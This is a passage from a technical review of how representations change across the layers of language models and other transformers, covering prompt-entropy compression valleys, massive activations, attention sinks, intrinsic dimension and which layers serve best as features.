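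They also applied the *logit lens*, which feeds an intermediate layer's features into the model's final classifier to see which token it would predict. These predictions approached the final answer mainly in the second half of the network, starting at about the layer where the additions shrink. Skipping a single layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the model's output as much as skipping an earlier layer. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the first half gathers information and the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

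The two findings can both be true because the logit lens reads every layer with weights suited to the last one, while He and Su fit a new regression at each layer. An early layer may contain information about the next token in directions that the regression would use but the final classifier ignores. The logit lens could therefore make early layers look less useful than they are. But even if each layer lowers the residual by the same factor, the layers may perform very different kinds of computation.

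Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more steps. If the total fall in the residual also stays the same, the factor per layer must be closer to 1 in deeper models. A 40-layer model with GPT-1's total fall of about 7% would need a factor of 0.998. He and Su leave open how depth affects the factor.

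## Language models measured without labels

The prediction residual of a language model falls from layer to layer, and so does separation fuzziness when the next tokens serve as classes. Measures that ignore the next token often switch between rising and falling across the layers. The best known is prompt entropy, which measures how widely the token vectors of one text spread over directions. In many models it drops in the middle layers and rises again near the output, a dip that researchers call a *compression valley*.

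### The dip in prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues computed prompt entropy on Wikipedia articles at every layer of Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and BERT. Pythia's entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. Mamba's curve is flatter, and BERT's entropy stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues attribute BERT's curve to its training, since a model that has access to the whole text has less need to discard information than one that predicts the next token. But Pythia and Mamba both predict the next token, so the training task can't explain the difference between their curves.

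The dip is common among transformers that predict the next token. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses a related measure, effective rank, to count the directions that a prompt's tokens occupy. In all 14 models tested, from four families, the count falls to a minimum inside the network and then rises. Rewriting the prompts doesn't remove the minimum. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, Skean and colleagues found deeper dips in the larger ones.

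The valley forms during training. In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy in the middle layers fell steadily over 143,000 training steps, while the earliest layers changed little after the start. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy in Pythia-1B dips briefly at steps 8 to 64, then falls by a larger amount after about step 1,000. From about step 4,000, layers 4 to 15 form a stable block with low entropy. So the valley appears early in training, whereas neural collapse in classifiers strengthens after the training error has reached zero.

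Skean and colleagues also measured entropy at several points inside each transformer layer. A layer has an attention step and then a small fully connected network (the *MLP*), and each adds its output to a running total through a residual connection. The outputs of the two steps were only mildly compressed, while entropy dropped markedly in the running total. The researchers conclude that the residual connections drive the valley. Another interpretation is that the total contains a large component from earlier layers that outweighs what the current layer adds.

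Entropy also depends on the text. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more of a text's tokens with copies of other tokens from the same text, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. Replacing them with random tokens from the whole vocabulary raised entropy, mostly in the first few layers. Longer texts have higher entropy because they have more token vectors, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length or a measure that corrects for length.

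### One token with a very long vector

In many models, prompt entropy seems to be low because one token's vector becomes enormously longer than the rest, rather than because the tokens of a text have become alike. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the valley in entropy to these *massive activations*, which usually occur on the token that marks the start of the text.

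In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, run on 7,500 school maths problems, prompt entropy dropped in the layers where the first token's vector grew to 1,000 or 10,000 times its earlier length. The layer-to-layer changes in entropy and vector length had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. In each model, this happens at the same layer for every input; in Pythia-410M, for example, it is layer 5. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

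To see why one long vector lowers the entropy, let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the direction of x₀. The largest squared singular value σ₁² of the token matrix is the most squared length that the vectors can have, in total, along any one direction. Along x₀ they have M + αR, so

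σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

All the squared singular values add up to M + R. The strongest direction's share of the total is therefore at least

p = (c + α)/(c + 1), where c = M/R.

Entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other directions. If the matrix has rank r, this gives

S₁ ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

As c grows, p approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero.

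Suppose a text has 101 tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its prompt entropy is log 101, or about 4.6. If the first vector grows to length 100 and the others don't change, M is 10,000, R is 100 and the entropy falls to 0.10. The tokens now seem to occupy about 1.1 directions instead of 101. Subtracting the average vector wouldn't fix this, because the first token would still be far from all the others.

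The bound was nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, so the long vector accounts for almost all of the compression measured there. Low prompt entropy in these layers is therefore poor evidence that the model has condensed the meaning of the text, since the other tokens may be as spread out as before. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would be a simple way to check whether they are.

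The recovery near the output has the same explanation. In the last layers, the first token's vector goes from over 1,000 times the average length of the others to under 10 times, mostly because the others grow. In the example, a first vector ten times as long as the rest gives an entropy of 3.0. In Gemma 7B, the imbalance arises in the opposite way, because the first token's vector is long from the beginning and the others shrink in the early layers, then grow again in the late ones.

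### Removing the long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran a causal test. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer's MLP makes the opening token's vector long, so they deleted only that MLP's contribution to that token. The vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in several stages. Deleting one stage weakened the compression, and deleting all of them removed it.

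This is good evidence that the long vector causes the dip in these models, but the size of the effect is unclear because the numbers are given as bits in some places and as normalised entropy, a share of the maximum, in others. If they are shares, the text keeps about half of its possible entropy after the deletion. If they are bits, 0.5 corresponds to only about 1.4 equally strong directions, so the text is still very compressed.

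The deletion also removed *attention sinks*. In the attention step, each token's vector receives a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. A sink is a token, usually the first, that gets much of the weight whatever the text is about. The vector a sink passes on is close to zero, so a part of the layer that attends mostly to the sink adds almost nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models use the long vector to stop tokens from mixing in the middle layers, after an early phase of broad mixing and before a late phase in which each token attends to a few specific positions.

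The long vector is less closely linked to the sinks than to entropy. Its average correlation with the sinks across models was 0.58, and in some models the sinks survived when the compression disappeared. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that a different normalisation step can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain. So the claim that sinks and valleys are "two sides of the same coin" is too strong, but the explanation of the valley doesn't depend on it.

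### Dimension across texts

Other researchers compare different texts or images instead of the tokens within one, and they find the opposite shape in the middle of the network. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) estimated the intrinsic dimension of features in the ESM-2 family of transformers, which learned to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, and the Image GPT (iGPT) family, which learned to predict the next pixel of an image. They represented each protein or image by the average of its token vectors.

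| Model family | Dimension at the early peak | Dimension after the peak | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (35 million to 3 billion parameters) | 20 to 32 | 5 to 7, over a long plateau | Rises again |
| iGPT (76 million to 1.4 billion) | 25 to 32 | About 22, at 30–40% of the depth | Second, lower peak in the two larger models |

Before training, the curve was flat. The early peak formed first, and only later did training compress the layers after it.

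The compressed layers were also the ones that grouped similar inputs best. Valeriani and colleagues took 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes and measured the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that had the same label. The share peaked about 40% of the way through the layers, at 0.15 in the smallest iGPT and 0.35 in the largest, although the models had never used the labels. For proteins, they measured the share of near neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives, which was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 at the last hidden layer.

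*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of language models. The researchers took five models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and represented each 20-token text by the vector of its last token. For every model and layer, they varied the neighbourhood size and chose a range in which the estimated dimension was stable. This matters because estimates of dimension in classifiers depend strongly on scale.

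The dimension was in the tens, far below the vectors' 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models it peaked between about layers 6 and 20, and in OPT between layers 17 and 23. A smaller peak followed near the output. The main peak was absent in untrained models and grew during Pythia's training. When the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on the input being real language.

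Around the peak, small classifiers trained on the features became worse at recovering a sentence's length and the words in it, but better at detecting swapped words or an implausible order of events. On these detection tasks, they reached nearly their top accuracy within the peak. Models that predicted the next token better also tended to have earlier peaks (a correlation of 0.65). That figure comes from 15 combinations of five models and three text collections, so it rests on only five independent models.

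Cheng and colleagues found abstract information where the dimension was high, and they note that Valeriani and colleagues found it where the dimension was low. The results differ mainly in where the information first appears. In the language models, accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak in dimension, so the later, lower-dimensional layers worked about as well. The two groups also used different vectors and tests.

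Effective rank, another measure of dimension, also changes direction more than once during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked it for last-token features across 15,000 texts in OLMo-2 and Pythia. It collapsed at the start of training, expanded two- to threefold, and then shrank, at intermediate layers as well as the last. They reproduced all three phases in a tiny linear model only when some classes were much more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Next-token prediction meets both conditions, unlike the setting where neural collapse usually appears.

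### How a peak and a dip can coincide

Cheng and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues both studied Llama 3 8B and Pythia-6.9B. In the middle layers of these models, the dimension across texts is high while the entropy within each text (prompt entropy) is low. These results are compatible because the two measures use different vectors. Prompt entropy includes the first token's vector, which is long enough to dominate the others. Cheng and colleagues use only the last token's vector from each text, so their data exclude the first token's vector.

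Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text, as Valeriani and colleagues do, wouldn't necessarily reveal the long vector either. In a model where each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, the opening marker has the same vector in every text. If the texts are equally long, this vector shifts all their averages by the same amount, so the distances between the averages don't change.

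NC1 compares another set of vectors, those for the examples in one class. The table adds NC1 to the earlier example of a text with 101 tokens. The dimensions and trace ratios are invented. For the trace ratio, all texts with the same next token form one class.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first token's vector (the others have length 1) | 1 | 100 | 10 |
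| Prompt entropy | 4.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Intrinsic dimension of last-token features | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Trace ratio of last-token features | 10 | 6 | 4 |

All three patterns can occur in one network. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, and NC1 compares examples within one class, so prompt entropy can dip while NC1 falls steadily.

A theorem by Skean and colleagues connects the two levels. It states that dataset entropy, computed from the average vector of each text, grows more slowly when prompt entropy is at its minimum than when it is at its maximum. But the proof omits the division by Tr K in their definition of entropy. Within each case, the average vectors point in random directions and have equal lengths, so with the division restored, dataset entropy is the same in both cases. The theorem also assumes that every token vector has length 1, which rules out the long vector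 that causes the dip.

### Are the compressed layers more useful?

Skean and colleagues tested the features of each layer on 32 tasks that use a single vector per text, such as sorting reviews, grouping articles by subject and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. Using the best layer instead of the last improved scores by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They chose the best layer by its score on the same tasks, so the reported gain is somewhat larger than a user could expect.

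Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the test on larger models and found the best scores at 25% to 75% of the depth, 10 to 20% above those of the early and late layers. They also used the logit lens to read a next-token prediction from each layer. *Perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the prediction is spread over, fell steadily from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. So the last layers improve predictions of the next token while making the features less useful for other tasks.

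Both groups connect the strong performance of middle layers with the entropy valley, but the evidence is weak. Within Pythia-410M, entropy and other measures correlate strongly with task scores across layers, though two curves that both bend in the middle of a network will often correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Intermediate layers also beat the last layer in BERT and Mamba, where prompt entropy barely dips or has a flatter curve.

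Results for newer models differ. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). They found the usual dip in entropy in the middle layers, but scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved in the early layers, fell at about 40% to 60% of the depth and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the last. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth.

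They also tested whether features follow meaning or wording. Each test used a sentence, its paraphrase, and a third sentence that shared most of the first one's words but had a different meaning. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third sentence. When token vectors were averaged, the pass rate often dipped briefly in the middle layers. A linear probe was also least accurate there at identifying which token a vector came from. The middle layers had lost much of the information about wording without a matching gain in information about meaning.

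One of the embedding models lets each token attend to the whole text. Its entropy stays nearly constant with depth, but its scores show a similar sag. The sag therefore doesn't require an entropy dip, and neither do good middle layers in BERT. The best layer seems to depend on the model and the task, and Rizwan et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. still disagree about where it lies in large models that predict the next token.

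### Why classifiers look different

Much of the contrast between language models and classifiers disappears when researchers use similar measures. Fuzziness falls with depth in both, and intrinsic dimension rises and then falls in many image classifiers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a similar expansion and late compression in models that make predictions from tables of data. Classifiers can also have their most reusable features below the last layer, as in the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues described. The 32 text tasks are new to a language model, so the fair comparison is with a classifier's accuracy on new classes, not on the ones it learned.

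Skean and colleagues used image models to look for the cause of the remaining differences. If sequences of words produce the mid-depth pattern, image models shouldn't show it. They compared five image transformers by training probes on every layer to classify ImageNet pictures.

| Model | What it learned to do | Where probe accuracy is highest |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Predict image labels | Last layers |
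| BEiT | Fill in hidden patches | Last layers |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches | Last layers |
| DINOv2 | Give similar features to altered copies of an image | Last layers |
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Middle layers |

Entropy also fell and then rose across AIM's layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that both patterns come from predicting the next piece of a sequence rather than from language. iGPT supports part of this conclusion, since it predicts the next pixel and its features match the image labels best at about 40% of its depth. Text itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

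These results are weaker evidence that the training objective is the cause. AIM is the only one of the five models trained to predict the next patch, and the models also differ in size, design and training data. ViT was trained to predict labels, so it is unsurprising that its last layer predicts them best. MAE is trained with a separate decoder that researchers then discard, so its "last layer" sits partway through the network that learned to reconstruct images.

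The protein model ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden pieces of its input, as BERT and BEiT did, yet its features recognised related proteins best on the middle plateau. Valeriani and colleagues compare such networks to autoencoders, which compress their input and then rebuild it. On that account, middle layers are best when the last layers have to rebuild details of the input, whether or not the model works from left to right. This fits the results for ESM-2, iGPT and MAE, but it doesn't explain BEiT's.

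The effect of the attention pattern on prompt entropy is hard to separate from that of the training objective. Next-token models let each token attend only to earlier ones, but BERT and ESM-2 don't have this restriction. According to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), Razzhigaev and colleagues found in 2024 that the dominance of a single direction peaks in the middle layers of next-token models and is flatter across the layers of models like BERT. These two kinds of model differ in both objective and attention pattern.

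Skean and colleagues also measured two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained with attention in both directions. One had higher prompt entropy than the original, and the other, which had an additional phase of supervised training, had lower. So attention in both directions doesn't by itself determine how much a model compresses, because later training can raise or lower entropy.

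Architecture affects entropy across layers even when the training objective stays the same. Mamba and Pythia both predict the next token, but Mamba, which has no attention and therefore no attention sinks, has a much flatter entropy curve. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one whose layers are narrower in the middle. In the ordinary model, entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers. In the variable-width model, entropy falls in the early layers but avoids this collapse. Width also complicates comparisons with convolutional classifiers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that transformer layers all produce vectors of the same size, whereas the sizes in convolutional networks change with depth. These changes could explain part of the rise and fall of dimension in convolutional classifiers.
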